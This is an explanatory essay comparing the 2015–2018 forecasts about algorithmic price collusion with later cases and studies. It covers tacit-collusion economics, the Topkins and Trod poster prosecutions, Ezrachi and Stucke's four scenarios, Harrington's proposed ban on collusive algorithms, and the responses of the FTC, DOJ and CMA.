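# Algorithmic price collusion: how the predictions of 2015 to 2018 compare with later cases and studies

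## Price collusion, pricing software and the line the law draws

A pricing algorithm is software that recommends or sets prices. Some follow a fixed rule, such as "match the cheapest rival", and others learn from data. Airlines, hotels and shops have used them for decades. Algorithmic collusion means that such software helps keep prices above the competitive level, whether or not the firms have agreed on anything.

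Around 2015, some legal scholars began to warn that algorithmic price collusion would become a serious problem and that competition law could not reach the worst of it. US enforcement agencies and many practising lawyers thought the existing rules were adequate. The two sides disagreed about the software but mostly agreed about how collusion works and what the law forbids, both of which long predate the software.

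### How rivals hold a price

Sellers of the same product have a reason to undercut each other. A seller who charges slightly less takes customers from the others, who then cut their prices, and the price falls towards cost. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to undercut each other. Its members are always tempted to break the agreement, because a secret discount is more profitable when the others keep their prices high.

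Rivals can sometimes get the same result without an agreement, by watching each other and reacting. Economists call this tacit collusion, and US lawyers also call it conscious parallelism. Maureen Ohlhausen (2017), then acting chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained it in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* with a version of an example that law schools have used for years. The FTC enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice.

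In a hypothetical desert town in 1970, three petrol stations charge the same price, and there are no others within 150 miles. Every Monday at 6 a.m., one owner raises the price on the station's sign by five cents a gallon, then lowers it again at 10 a.m. The owner never discusses this with the other two, but they can see the sign, and in time each may independently decide to match the increase and keep it. If all three stations then stay at the higher price, customers pay five cents more per gallon, though nobody has broken the law.

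The four hours let the first station propose a higher price and risk only one slow morning if nobody follows. Ohlhausen also stressed that the story depends on its details. The product is identical everywhere, so no station can claim that its product is worth more. Sales are small and frequent, so a failed attempt loses little money. There are only three sellers, and each can read the others' prices from across the road. She argued that if any one of these conditions is missing, the arrangement will generally fall apart by itself.

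### What the arithmetic says

Economists have a short formula for when this kind of arrangement can last. Suppose *n* identical firms sell an identical product. If all of them charge the monopoly price (the price a single seller would choose), they earn a total profit of π per period, or π/*n* each. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, and so almost all of π, for one period. Once the others notice, they cut their prices to cost permanently, and no firm earns a profit again.

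Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar of profit that arrives one period from now. Holding the price is worth

π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (*n*(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth π. So holding is at least as good as cheating when *n*(1 − δ) ≤ 1, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, the three petrol stations need 0.67, and six firms need 0.83. Collusion is harder in larger groups because each firm has a smaller market share to lose and can gain more by undercutting the others.

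If rivals can answer a price cut within a week and the interest rate is 10% a year, a dollar due next week is worth 1.10 to the power of −1/52, or about $0.998, today. That is far above the minimum needed for six firms to hold the monopoly price. If the six could earn $600 a week between them at that price, a firm that undercut the others would take $600 instead of $100 for one week, a gain of $500. It would then lose $100 a week forever, a loss worth about $54,500 today at that interest rate. Taken literally, the condition would let more than 500 firms hold the monopoly price.

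Five hundred petrol stations could not plausibly collude by reading each other's signs. So impatience rarely stops firms from colluding, and the obstacles must lie in the formula's assumptions.

One assumption is that everybody notices a price cut. Slow detection alone does little to undermine collusion. At 10% interest, six firms can still hold their price if a cheat goes unnoticed for almost two years. The greater problem is cuts that rivals never identify, such as a private discount to a large buyer. A firm whose sales have dropped may have been undercut, or it may have had a bad month. If it retaliates every time, it starts price wars when nobody has cheated, and if it never does, rivals can cheat without being punished.

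The other assumption is that the firms have already settled on a price. The inequality doesn't determine which price, because it holds equally for any price between cost and the monopoly level, and charging cost for ever is also a stable outcome. Three stations selling one grade of petrol may settle on an obvious increase, such as five cents. Firms with different costs, or with thousands of products, will each prefer different prices and have to converge without talking.

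Pricing software bears on both of these obstacles but hardly at all on patience. Repricing every 15 minutes instead of every week raises the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.999997, a negligible change. The software might matter because it can check every rival's posted price on every product and respond by a known rule. The Justice Department and the FTC accepted part of this argument in a joint note for *Algorithms and Collusion*, a 2017 OECD discussion among competition authorities. They wrote that where automated pricing is widespread, it probably reduces what a firm can gain by defecting from a cartel. They added that it also reduces the gain from discounting in a market with no cartel, because rivals match those cuts quickly too.

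### Why the law looks for an agreement

Customers in the desert town pay the same extra five cents whether the station owners agreed on the price in private or only watched each other's signs. In the United States, the agreement is a crime, but matching prices without one is lawful, for a practical reason. According to Ohlhausen, there is "no sensible remedy" for parallel pricing, because a court would have to order each station to set its price while ignoring prices that anyone can see from the road. A federal appeals court made the same point in 1992, while conceding that such pricing is undesirable. The only order that would work is one that fixes the price, which would make the court a price regulator.

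This argument concerns what judges can do, and it does not help the customer. US enforcers try to address the harm indirectly, by challenging mergers that would leave a market looking like the desert town and by pursuing agreements between competitors and exchanges of sensitive non-public information. Ohlhausen described an agreement as the glue for groups that could not otherwise coordinate. Hidden prices, differing products and large numbers of competitors make tacit collusion fail, but competitors who can talk to each other can get round these obstacles.

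The US note to the OECD describes an agreement in this sense as a common understanding among competitors, which may be informal. Agreeing to follow a pricing formula can be as illegal, it adds, as agreeing on a specific price. Similarly, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asks whether there was a "concurrence of wills" between the firms. It can also act against a looser "concerted practice", in which competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

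In the UK the line is less sharp, because the regulator can investigate a whole market. As the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains, the regulator may then be able to remedy coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding.

Once a US court has found an agreement, it must decide which test to apply. Some agreements, above all price fixing, are illegal without any proof of harm. Under this per se rule, defendants cannot argue that their price was reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the actual harm to competition against the benefits. Rule-of-reason cases are slower and more expensive for plaintiffs, and defendants win them far more often. A lawsuit over pricing software can therefore depend both on whether there was an agreement and on which test applies to it.

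The law is harder to apply when competitors never deal with each other directly. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, they coordinate through a third party (the hub), such as a shared supplier or customer, which makes a separate deal (a spoke) with each of them. There must also be a rim, meaning evidence that the competitors had a common understanding among themselves. The US note gives the example of a hub that assures each firm that its commitment binds only if all the others commit too. The leading cases did not involve algorithms. The retailer Toys "R" Us organised an agreement among competing toy makers, and Apple did the same with book publishers, partly through separate contracts with each.

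Without a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, there are only separate deals with the same company, which is ordinary business, as when competing firms use the same accountant. A software vendor that sets prices for many rivals is an obvious candidate for a hub, but what counts as a rim in that case was an open question when the forecasts began.

### The poster sellers

The first prosecutions over pricing software concerned wall posters on Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers list goods on Amazon's site and set their own prices. In Britain, GB eye, a producer in Sheffield, sold posters wholesale to Trod, an online retailer in Birmingham. From about March 2010 GB eye also sold directly to the public on Amazon's UK site, often for less than Trod charged, and Trod complained.

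The CMA (2016) used the firms' emails to reconstruct what happened next. GB eye first eased off its price cutting on some products, and its orders fell from 416 on one Monday to 231 on the next. So the two firms agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and, in the words of a GB eye employee, to "put prices up and share the sales".

Trod and GB eye first tried to carry out their agreement by hand, starting with 30 products. Although the deal was explicit and involved only two sellers with public prices, it was failing within three weeks. On 24 March 2011 a senior Trod manager complained that GB eye had not raised its prices. GB eye's employee answered that the prices had gone up the night before and that Trod was still undercutting them. This happened because Trod's existing repricing software had failed to save GB eye on its "ignore list" of sellers not to undercut. By mid-April the Trod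 manager was calling the GB eye employee a liar and threatening to go back to selling every poster at a loss.

GB eye's products appeared on about 16,000 Amazon listings, too many to follow by hand, so it bought its own repricing software. From 14 April the program priced 25p below the cheapest competitor, unless that was Trod, in which case it matched Trod's price. Trod used a different program, which adjusted prices every 15 minutes and was set not to undercut GB eye.

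If Trod charged £3.99 for a poster and no other seller was cheaper, GB eye also charged £3.99. If another seller offered it at £3.75, GB eye cut its price to £3.50, which the deal allowed because both firms remained free to undercut other sellers. On the day the software went live, GB eye's employee reported having the same price as Trod on 99% of listings.

The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015, but people had to maintain it. In August 2012 Amazon changed how it shared data, so GB eye's program could no longer recognise Trod and started undercutting it. Trod retaliated by taking GB eye off its ignore list until the firms had fixed the fault. The firms also still had to discuss how high prices should go. Where they were the only two sellers, Trod's program ignored GB eye and could price above GB eye's maximum. In June 2011 Trod complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap,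 and GB eye's employee offered to raise the maximum.

The software monitored and matched prices, while people chose them by email and telephone. The CMA treated the software as a reason for a heavier penalty because it had made cheating harder. GB eye's employee observed that the gaps in the emails may have been periods when everything was working. A cartel with more reliable software would therefore have left less evidence for investigators. The CMA did not have to find this cartel, because GB eye reported it in July 2015 in exchange for immunity.

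The American case covers September 2013 to January 2014, and Trod appears in it again. According to *What About Bob?* (Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen, 2024), lawyers commonly cite its first prosecution, *United States v. Topkins*, as the first in which the Justice Department alleged that a pricing algorithm had furthered a violation. David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters and prints. According to the charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), he discussed prices with other poster sellers, agreed with them to adopt particular algorithms, and then wrote code that made the company's off-the-shelf software set prices accordingly.

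The division of labour resembled that in the British case. According to the US note to the OECD, one seller's program set its price just below the lowest price from anyone outside the conspiracy, and another seller's program matched the first seller's price. The conspirators spot-checked the results, but once the rules were in place the scheme needed little other intervention.

All three US defendants pleaded guilty, starting with Topkins in 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) put the affected sales at $575,000 and recommended the minimum fine of $20,000 in return for cooperation against the others. The sentencing guidelines also gave a range of 6 to 12 months in prison. Trod pleaded guilty in August 2016 and agreed to a $50,000 fine, on US sales of at least $175,000 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016).

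Daniel Aston, Trod's director and part owner, took longer to plead guilty. A grand jury indicted him in August 2015, but Spanish police did not arrest him until May 2018. He pleaded guilty in January 2019, as the department reported in *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* (2019), and the time he had already spent in Spanish custody counted towards his sentence.

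In Britain the CMA fined Trod £163,371, but the company was already insolvent. GB eye paid no fine because it had confessed first. Aston also accepted a five-year ban on running UK companies, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016).

The case involved small sums and was legally simple, because people had agreed in writing not to compete and the software carried out their agreement. In 2017 the US agencies used it as an example of existing law working as intended. In 2026 the CMA still classed it as "classic" collusion, the first and least controversial of four scenarios that the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described.

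The charge against Topkins became public in April 2015, so the people who made forecasts over the next three years already knew about it, and it cannot be used to test those forecasts. They disagreed about markets where an investigator would find no emails like those in the Topkins case, because each firm had bought its software separately or the software had learned to set prices by itself.

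## What the alarmed academics predicted

The best-known warnings about such markets came from Ariel Ezrachi, of Oxford, and Maurice Stucke, of the University of Tennessee, who published a paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion*, in 2015 and a book, *Virtual Competition*, in 2016. Their writings largely drove the debate, according to *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, a July 2017 legal blog post from Wolters Kluwer. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, had argued earlier, in a 2012 lecture, that firms would not be liable if autonomous programs colluded on their behalf. Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, started publishing on the subject in 2013. Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa, joined the debate later.

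Few of the academics' predictions came with a date, and most applied only to certain kinds of market. The predictions still contain claims that later evidence could check.

### Four scenarios

Ezrachi and Stucke described four ways in which software could support high prices. In the first, the *messenger*, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as the poster sellers did. Ezrachi and Stucke's note for the OECD meeting, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), called this case legally "unremarkable" because the technology does not change what the people did.

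In the *hub-and-spoke* scenario, competitors buy their pricing from the same outside company. Each has a legitimate reason, since the vendor has more data and better programs than one client could afford on its own. But the vendor sets prices for firms that ought to be competing, perhaps using data from all of them. The usual example at the time was Uber, whose app sets the fares for drivers who would otherwise compete. A private lawsuit accused Uber's chief executive of price fixing.

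In the *predictable agent* scenario, each firm installs its own program, with no shared vendor, to track rivals' prices and match any cut at once. The six firms in the earlier example earn $600 a week between them. A firm that undercuts the others gains $500 if they take a week to respond, but only about five cents if they take a minute. Every firm can predict this reaction, so none has a reason to cut. Raising prices also gets easier. The station owner in the desert town had to risk four hours of lost sales, whereas a program can try a higher price for a few seconds and withdraw it if nobody follows. The managers understand these effects and may design their programs with them in mind, but they never agree on anything.

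In the *autonomous machine* scenario, which Ezrachi and Stucke also called the digital eye, the managers don't know about the collusion. They set a self-learning program to maximise profit, and it finds by trial and error that high prices backed by retaliation earn the most. Ezrachi and Stucke had no real-market example of this, so they pointed to games. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top poker players with moves that the players could not always interpret. In an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, two programs had learned to cooperate when cooperation brought higher rewards. Ezrachi and Stucke wrote only that it would be interesting to see whether pricing programs would do the same.

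The poster prosecutions had already shown that the law could handle the messenger scenario. The other three scenarios would have effects that researchers could look for. If the hub-and-spoke scenario is right, customers of the same vendor should charge similar and higher prices. If the predictable agent scenario is right, margins should rise once several competitors have automated their pricing, even without any contact between them. The autonomous machine scenario requires learning programs to reach high prices by themselves, first in a laboratory and then in real shops.

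### Which markets they had in mind

Ezrachi and Stucke wrote that algorithmic tacit collusion "will not affect every (or even most) markets". It needs a few sellers with similar products, and prices that rivals' software can see. The sellers must be able to punish a price cut quickly. It must be hard for new competitors to enter and undercut the group, and customers must buy often and in small amounts, so that no single buyer can tempt a seller with a big order.

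The desert town already meets these conditions. The forecast was that software would create more markets like it. Ezrachi and Stucke quoted a maxim that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. They were not sure the maxim was true, but they expected software to extend tacit collusion beyond duopolies "to perhaps markets dominated by 5 or 6 players".

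This is the most precise forecast in their note, but the evidence for it was fairly thin. It came from studies of petrol stations in Chile, Germany and Perth, where prices or margins had risen after governments put every station's price online. None of these studies measured the effect of pricing software. Ezrachi and Stucke argued that software would help sellers learn to coordinate faster than the six big sellers in Perth, who had taken 12 years. But the law in Perth fixed each station's price for 24 hours, so those sellers had learned to coordinate even though they couldn't answer a price cut on the same day. Later in the note, Ezrachi and Stucke list this rule as a possible remedy, because a delay might let a discounter profit. Perth is therefore weak evidence that coordination depends on fast retaliation.

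Gal (2017), in *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, made a similar forecast from theory. She started from three conditions that the economist George Stigler set out in 1964: firms have to reach an understanding on terms, detect departures from it and make a credible threat to retaliate. A fourth condition is that outsiders cannot easily enter the market. Gal argued that algorithms can help firms meet the first three.

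She thought that software with enough data may be better than a manager at telling a rival's cheating from an ordinary fall in demand, and so may avoid pointless price wars. She argued that sellers might be able to reach an understanding even outside an oligopoly, because a program can quickly calculate the most profitable joint price for many sellers. She also pointed out that a pricing program works as a kind of commitment. Rivals who can read its rule, or infer it from enough past prices, know how it will respond, and the threat of that response is more believable if the rule is hard to change.

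Gal did not think pricing software would make coordination possible in every industry. Coordination would still fail where entry is easy, or where demand swings too much for anyone to spot cheating. Her standard for later studies was to compare a market that uses pricing software with the same market without it. Comparing online markets with physical shops could mislead, because online markets may be harder to coordinate for other reasons, such as the number of choices customers have.

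The economist Bruno Salcedo made the boldest theoretical claim, proving that collusion between pricing programs is inevitable under certain conditions. The programs must be able to work out each other's rules, and firms must revise their programs only occasionally. Gal and Harrington both cited the result and noted how much it depends on these conditions.

Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyeső assessed how algorithms affect the market features that economists associate with collusion in the OECD secretariat's background note for the same meeting. They judged that algorithms make collusion more likely by making prices more visible and interaction more frequent, and less likely by encouraging innovation and giving firms different costs. They found the effect on the number of firms and on barriers to entry unclear, and expected no significant effect through demand. They concluded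 that the overall effect was uncertain, although the changes in visibility and frequency seemed more substantial than the others.

They also described a way of coordinating prices that is not among the four scenarios. A program could signal a proposed increase by briefly changing its price in the middle of the night, when few customers are shopping but rivals' software is still monitoring prices. Airlines had done something similar in the early 1990s. According to the US Justice Department, they announced fare increases weeks ahead through a shared database and put them into effect if their rivals announced the same.

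The note shows mathematically that firms can always sustain collusion, however many there are, if prices are perfectly visible and the delay before rivals retaliate shrinks to zero. But by the earlier calculation, more than 500 firms could already hold the monopoly price when rivals take a week to respond, so the result is little help in judging what software adds.

The OECD's economists acknowledged that the model's conditions, perfect visibility and instant retaliation, are rare, and that firms may never start an arrangement that could last. In a large group, each firm would rather stay out and benefit from the others' high prices.

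### One vendor for many rivals

Ezrachi and Stucke illustrated the hub-and-spoke scenario with petrol in Rotterdam. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in May 2017 that stations there used pricing software from the Danish company a2i Systems. At times the stations' prices moved in parallel, by more than two US cents a gallon within a few hours of each other. Ezrachi and Stucke generalised from this that when competitors in a market already susceptible to tacit collusion use a single provider, one may expect "greater alignment of pricing decisions and higher prices overall". They expected a stronger effect if the sellers also shared a pool of data.

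They called the example anecdotal, which is fair. Prices in Rotterdam often dropped early in the morning and rose towards the end of the day. Independent sellers would do the same if their customers followed the same daily pattern.

Other evidence about a2i was more suggestive. Its clients included OK Benzin, a Danish chain with about 700 stations and a quarter of the country's retail fuel market. Danish stations had changed prices up to 20 times a day in the years before 2012, and OK Benzin wanted software that would avoid price wars or make them cheaper. In a separate test, a group using a2i's software averaged margins 5% higher than a group without it.

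A higher margin could mean that the software had weakened competition, or that it was better at finding customers who would pay more, as a2i's chief executive described it. Both explanations predict higher prices, so a fair test of the forecast has to look for an effect that only coordination would produce. One possible sign is a larger price increase where several rivals have adopted such software than where only one has.

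Another of their forecasts is harder to test. Ezrachi and Stucke accepted that secret discounts can break up tacit collusion, but they feared that sellers would collude on the posted price, which loyal customers and low spenders pay, while using personal data to offer big spenders just enough to win them over. They cited an experiment with about 1.5 million customers of MGM's Las Vegas casinos, in which better-targeted promotions added between $1 million and $5 million in profit per campaign. The experiment showed that better targeting can raise profits, but it did not test for collusion. Finding many discounts or none would not refute the forecast, because both are consistent with this kind of collusion.

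### What the law would miss

Ezrachi and Stucke made a more definite forecast about the law. They wrote that most countries' competition laws allow a firm to use software to monitor rivals and set its own price, even if prices end up above the competitive level. They therefore expected the law to cover the messenger and some hub-and-spoke arrangements, but to be hard to apply to the predictable agent and the autonomous machine.

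The academics also considered other remedies. In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and does not mention agreements. But in a 1984 case, a federal appeals court required evidence of either an agreement, tacit or express, or oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Most firms can give a legitimate reason for automating their prices. Merger control can stop a market from becoming concentrated, but it does not help if the switch to software itself causes the collusion. Regulators could audit the programs, but programs change as they learn, and a complex neural network may be impossible to audit.

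Their main proposal was a "collusion incubator", in which agencies would run pricing programs against each other in a simulated market and test what makes collusion more or less stable. They did not claim that any of their proposals would solve the problem.

Mehra raised the alarm before Ezrachi and Stucke but drew a different conclusion about policy. He used a standard economic model of markets with few sellers to argue that "robo-sellers", his term for the combination of mass data collection, algorithmic processing and automated pricing, could strengthen tacit collusion. Yet Mehra (2017) warned against a rush to prosecute. He considered the poster cases easy and wrote that, beyond them and the Uber lawsuit, the danger "remains theoretical". He thought that prosecutors who acted too early could destroy real benefits.

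Mehra's main example of those benefits was an estimate by economists from Oxford, Chicago and Uber that the service was worth $2.9 billion to riders in four US cities in 2015, beyond what they paid. That figure is the value of having Uber at all, so it doesn't show whether fares would be lower if drivers set their own. His more useful suggestion was to give agencies access to sellers' data, which might let them measure directly whether the software helps or harms customers.

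### Harrington's case for a new rule

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, examined the hardest scenario. He imagined two competitors, such as online booksellers, whose managers each adopt a learning program without knowing that the other has too. Profits dip slightly at first, then prices rise and settle above their old level. Neither manager understands why, but both are pleased and keep their programs.

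Harrington argued that nobody in this scenario has broken section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute US courts apply to price fixing. The courts require a meeting of minds and, in practice, evidence that the firms communicated. The managers chose their programs independently and did not foresee the result, so there was no meeting of minds.

Harrington also considered whether the programs themselves could have an understanding. He cited the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can follow rules for manipulating symbols without understanding them. Even if Searle is wrong, a prosecutor would have to prove that each program understood that the other was pricing high on the same understanding. Harrington doubted that a court would accept such proof.

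Some lawyers disagreed, arguing that software is always a product of its programmers, who can program it to comply with the law. Harrington replied that the law forbids communication between competitors, and that a program can obey it and still coordinate through its prices. The station owners in the desert town lawfully coordinated in this way.

He then asked why the law requires communication at all. In his definition, collusion is a strategy that rewards rivals for keeping the price high and punishes them for cutting it, and high prices are only the result. In his simplest example, two firms each earn 3 per period if both price high and 2 if both price low, while a firm that undercuts the other earns 4. Undercutting gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every period of punishment. Without discounting, it is unprofitable if the rival would respond with at least two periods of low prices. When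 people set prices, this strategy exists only in their heads, so courts have to look for communication as a sign of it, but when software sets prices, the strategy is in the code.

Harrington's remedy was a per se ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties. Investigators would read the code or, where that is hopeless, feed the program data and record the prices that it sets. To decide which algorithms to ban, he proposed looking for a high value of

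Pr(banned | collusive) / Pr(banned | competitive),

the probability that the ban catches a collusive algorithm, divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. Researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets, identify the properties that appear only when prices end up too high, and then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden.

His tentative candidate was exact price matching. It is common in known cases of collusion, whereas in standard models of competition a firm might respond to a rival's 10% price increase with a 5% increase. He offered this only as an illustration. A rule against exact matching would catch every seller whose software matches the cheapest rival.

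Harrington's proposal answers the old objection that parallel pricing has no sensible remedy, because a judge could order a firm to remove a rule from its program but cannot order a station owner to ignore a rival's posted prices. He suggested that the FTC could enforce the ban under section 5. He admitted that its practicality was an open question, partly because a learning program may have changed by the time anyone tests it.

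### The evidence they had

Ezrachi and Stucke rejected the charge that they were speculating. They wrote that their account "simply describes the current state of technology". That claim was reasonable for the software, but they had little evidence of its effect on competition. They also said that most of the strategies they described did not yet use the most advanced neural networks.

According to the OECD note, there was "still no empirical evidence" of how algorithms affected prices or competition in real markets, and it was not clear how self-learning programs would reach a collusive outcome.

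A year later, Harrington wrote that nobody had found autonomous programs colluding in an actual market. Programs had learned to collude in very simple simulations, but researchers had not yet tested them in a reasonably sophisticated one. He called himself agnostic about how easily collusion would happen in practice, but thought it "highly possible in the near future".

He gave two reasons for working on a remedy anyway. First, experts had misjudged online markets before. Twenty years earlier they had emphasised how easily firms could enter and customers could compare prices, and had not foreseen a retailer as dominant as Amazon. Second, if scholars waited for the first case, judges would have to invent a doctrine in a hurry, and later courts might be stuck with their mistakes.

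## What sceptical agencies, economists and lawyers predicted

Harrington wanted a rule against collusive software ready before the first case. The US officials who would have had to enforce it did not think they needed one. Among other sceptics, several economists thought that pricing programs could not learn to collude, while business groups mainly opposed new regulation. Someone could hold any one of these views without the others, so a single case or study cannot settle them all.

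### A guy named Bob

In her May 2017 speech about the desert town, Ohlhausen called some of the concerns about algorithms "a bit alarmist". If the station owners bought binoculars to read each other's signs from their offices, she argued, tacit coordination would become easier, but nobody would ban binoculars. She viewed one firm's use of pricing software the same way. But executives who program their software to send signals that only rivals' software can detect are fixing prices, and it makes no legal difference whether they use algorithms or Morse code.

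Ohlhausen's best-known example is a shared vendor that knows its clients' confidential strategies and programs its algorithm to maximise prices across the industry. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is not allowed to collect confidential strategies from everybody in a market and then tell them all how to price, an algorithm probably isn't either.

The Bob test works well for her example, where the strategies are confidential and Bob advises everyone. It is less helpful if Bob mixes public and private data, if his clients often ignore his advice, or if they do not know who else he works for. It also doesn't settle whether a court should condemn Bob's clients under the per se rule or weigh the harm under the rule of reason.

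If six firms each employ their own Bob, who watches the other firms' posted prices and matches every cut, nobody has broken the law under Ohlhausen's test. Ezrachi and Stucke would have accepted that answer for the predictable agent, but they thought this gap in the law would matter. Ohlhausen expected such coordination usually to fail without legal intervention.

Ohlhausen also expected the Justice Department's leniency programme to keep working well against cartels that use algorithms. Software might help conspirators to hide, she said, but cartels have always hidden. The programme overcomes this secrecy by rewarding members who confess early and punishing the others heavily. She cited about $11 billion in criminal fines since 1997 and an average prison sentence of 22 months in recent years.

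The British poster case fits that forecast, because GB eye confessed in exchange for immunity. But the $11 billion comes only from cartels the department caught, so it doesn't show how many escaped. Leniency also depends on somebody knowing they have something to confess, and two managers whose programs learned to collude by themselves would have nothing to report.

### What the agencies left out

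Three days after the speech, the Justice Department and the FTC set out the legal position more exactly in their note to the OECD. Competing firms might each sign a contract with the same vendor on the common understanding that the others will use the same algorithm. Evidence of that understanding could prove an illegal agreement even if the firms never spoke to each other. Firms that "unknowingly" buy the same software are unlikely to be liable, even if it aligns their prices.

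Ezrachi and Stucke's *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* cites a 2016 ruling that had already found something close to the agencies' first proposition plausible. In the private lawsuit against Uber's chief executive, the judge found that drivers could plausibly have signed up on the understanding that other drivers were agreeing to the same pricing algorithm. The plaintiffs had not yet proved this, so the ruling showed only that the claim was worth hearing.

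Firms would fall between the agencies' two examples if they knew their rivals used the same vendor and welcomed it, but had promised each other nothing. Ezrachi and Stucke asked whether such firms would be liable, a question the agencies had not answered. Firms could learn who else uses a vendor from its advertising. For example, a2i published a case study on its website about its work for OK Benzin.

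The agencies relied on merger control to deal with coordination without an agreement. In a footnote to the same note, they put the effect of pricing algorithms on merger analysis "beyond the scope of this paper", so they did not say how the software should change their use of merger control.

In another footnote, the agencies assumed that people write the pricing program. They said machine learning might in theory produce decisions that nobody had programmed, but such scenarios seemed "too speculative to consider at this time". They left open whether programs could learn to collude and declined to discuss the question at the meeting, even though the hardest of Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios depended on it.

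Other authorities at the meeting did consider it, according to the OECD's published summaries. Italy's competition authority thought current law was adequate where firms use algorithms to commit an infringement. It expected self-learning programs to pose more complex challenges, but considered it too early to decide on regulation. The European Commission compared an algorithm to an employee working under a firm's direction, which makes the firm liable for what the algorithm does. This comparison does not make independent price matching illegal.

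### A more worried commissioner

Terrell McSweeny, another FTC commissioner, described concerns about algorithmic tacit collusion as "largely theoretical" but "not fanciful" in *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects* (2017), a speech she gave in Oxford the day before Ohlhausen's. She cited a2i's petrol trial but accepted that its higher margins need not have come from coordination.

She was concerned mainly because competition often depends on managers' limitations. In many markets where coordination is possible, firms still compete hard because none can trust the others to keep prices up. US law discourages coordination by sending executives to prison if they arrange it by talking to each other. Software that processes more data and reacts faster than managers can might let firms coordinate without talking, which would benefit firms and harm customers.

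Ohlhausen had listed the reasons why informal coordination breaks down and treated them as fairly permanent. Some, such as differences in firms' costs or products, remain when software sets prices. Others, such as slow reactions and poor information about rivals, are what pricing software is meant to overcome. Neither commissioner had the data to show which of these usually protects customers.

McSweeny thought pricing algorithms could benefit consumers and did not want to outlaw them. If researchers found that algorithms made coordination easier, she said, the agencies might have to be more aggressive about mergers that increase the risk of coordination. She also asked for research on whether smarter programs reach a collusive outcome "without being programmed to do so". Four days later, her agency signed the note that set this question aside.

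### The British ranking

The CMA's economists went further than the US agencies and ranked the risks. Their working paper *Pricing algorithms* (October 2018) reviewed the research and reported conversations with two companies that sold pricing services to Amazon sellers. It treated software that carries out an explicit deal as ordinary price fixing, and compared how likely the other three scenarios were to cause tacit coordination.

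The CMA judged the hub-and-spoke scenario the most immediate risk because firms only have to adopt the same pricing model. An outside vendor can easily become the hub, perhaps without realising it. But the CMA did not think that shared software was enough by itself to produce collusion, because each client could still switch the software off and undercut the rest, and might not know that its rivals used it.

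The risk is greater if the clients let the vendor set their prices. The CMA suggested checking how much of the market had done so, and whether the vendor used nonpublic data from several competitors to set prices or train the program. It also suggested checking whether the program maximised the clients' joint profit, which it might do if the vendor earned a share of all their sales. In the earlier example, six firms earn $600 a week between them. Such a vendor would gain nothing by helping one client take the whole market, because the other five would lose what that client gained. It would earn less once the others cut their prices too.

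The CMA thought that the predictable agent and the autonomous machine could also cause coordination once algorithms were advanced enough and widely used, but it was unclear how likely this was. Researchers had made programs collude in simulated markets, but they had usually assigned each firm a program and did not let firms switch. The simulations therefore did not show why a real firm would keep a program that holds prices high instead of replacing it with one that undercuts its rivals.

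Small disturbances also made collusion less successful. In a 1996 experiment, programs played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. They earned less when there was a 1% or 5% chance that a move would be misreported. In another study, firms in a model market kept changing their price or output in the same direction while profits rose and reversed when profits fell. The firms colluded, but stopped once each firm's costs or demand varied slightly.

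The programs in these studies were also often identical. David Foster, of the consultancy Frontier Economics, simulated several competitors that set prices by trial and error. They reached a collusive outcome if all of them used the same method, but not if only one large firm did.

The CMA's economists thought the predictable agent scenario depended on advanced algorithms, which fits badly with the rest of their reasoning. They found that simple programs cooperated more often than complex ones, and they thought tacit coordination was most likely with simple, transparent rules such as price matching, which Amazon already offered to its sellers. This evidence suggests that the scenario depended more on widespread adoption than on better technology.

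The CMA also expected software to cause the most trouble in markets already close to coordination, where it might be "the last piece of the puzzle". The CMA thought it "less likely than not" that software would sustain collusion in highly competitive markets, which literally means only that the probability was below 50%. Ezrachi and Stucke could accept most of these predictions.

Ezrachi and Stucke disagreed more with the CMA about personalised prices, which they thought could coexist with collusion. The CMA argued that extensive personalised pricing would make tacit collusion significantly less likely, because rivals could not see what each customer paid. But it found little personalised pricing in practice. It found none in its own tests, and researchers for the European Commission found price differences in only 6% of their tests, with a median difference below 1.6%.

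The CMA's ranking left out the case that its chief economic adviser, Mike Walker, had named as his main concern in a talk in April 2018. According to Majumdar (2018), Walker worried most about software carrying out a deal that people had already made, as with the posters. Walker thought the wider question was still unsettled.

### Could programs learn to collude?

The sceptical economists focused on how a group of sellers first settles on a high price. Three sellers who can each choose from 100 prices have many possible arrangements and no obvious way to pick one, though people can discuss the choice. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis argued in a 2017 presentation that such problems are hard to solve without communication, even in very simple games.

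Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, drew on laboratory markets in which people play the sellers. In many of these studies, groups of more than two needed some form of communication to collude. Schwalbe accepted that programs might learn to communicate, but thought they could so far do so only in a limited way. He concluded that algorithmic collusion was "currently" not a particularly important concern, and that competition authorities should use their limited resources on problems such as the abuse of dominant positions by large online platforms.

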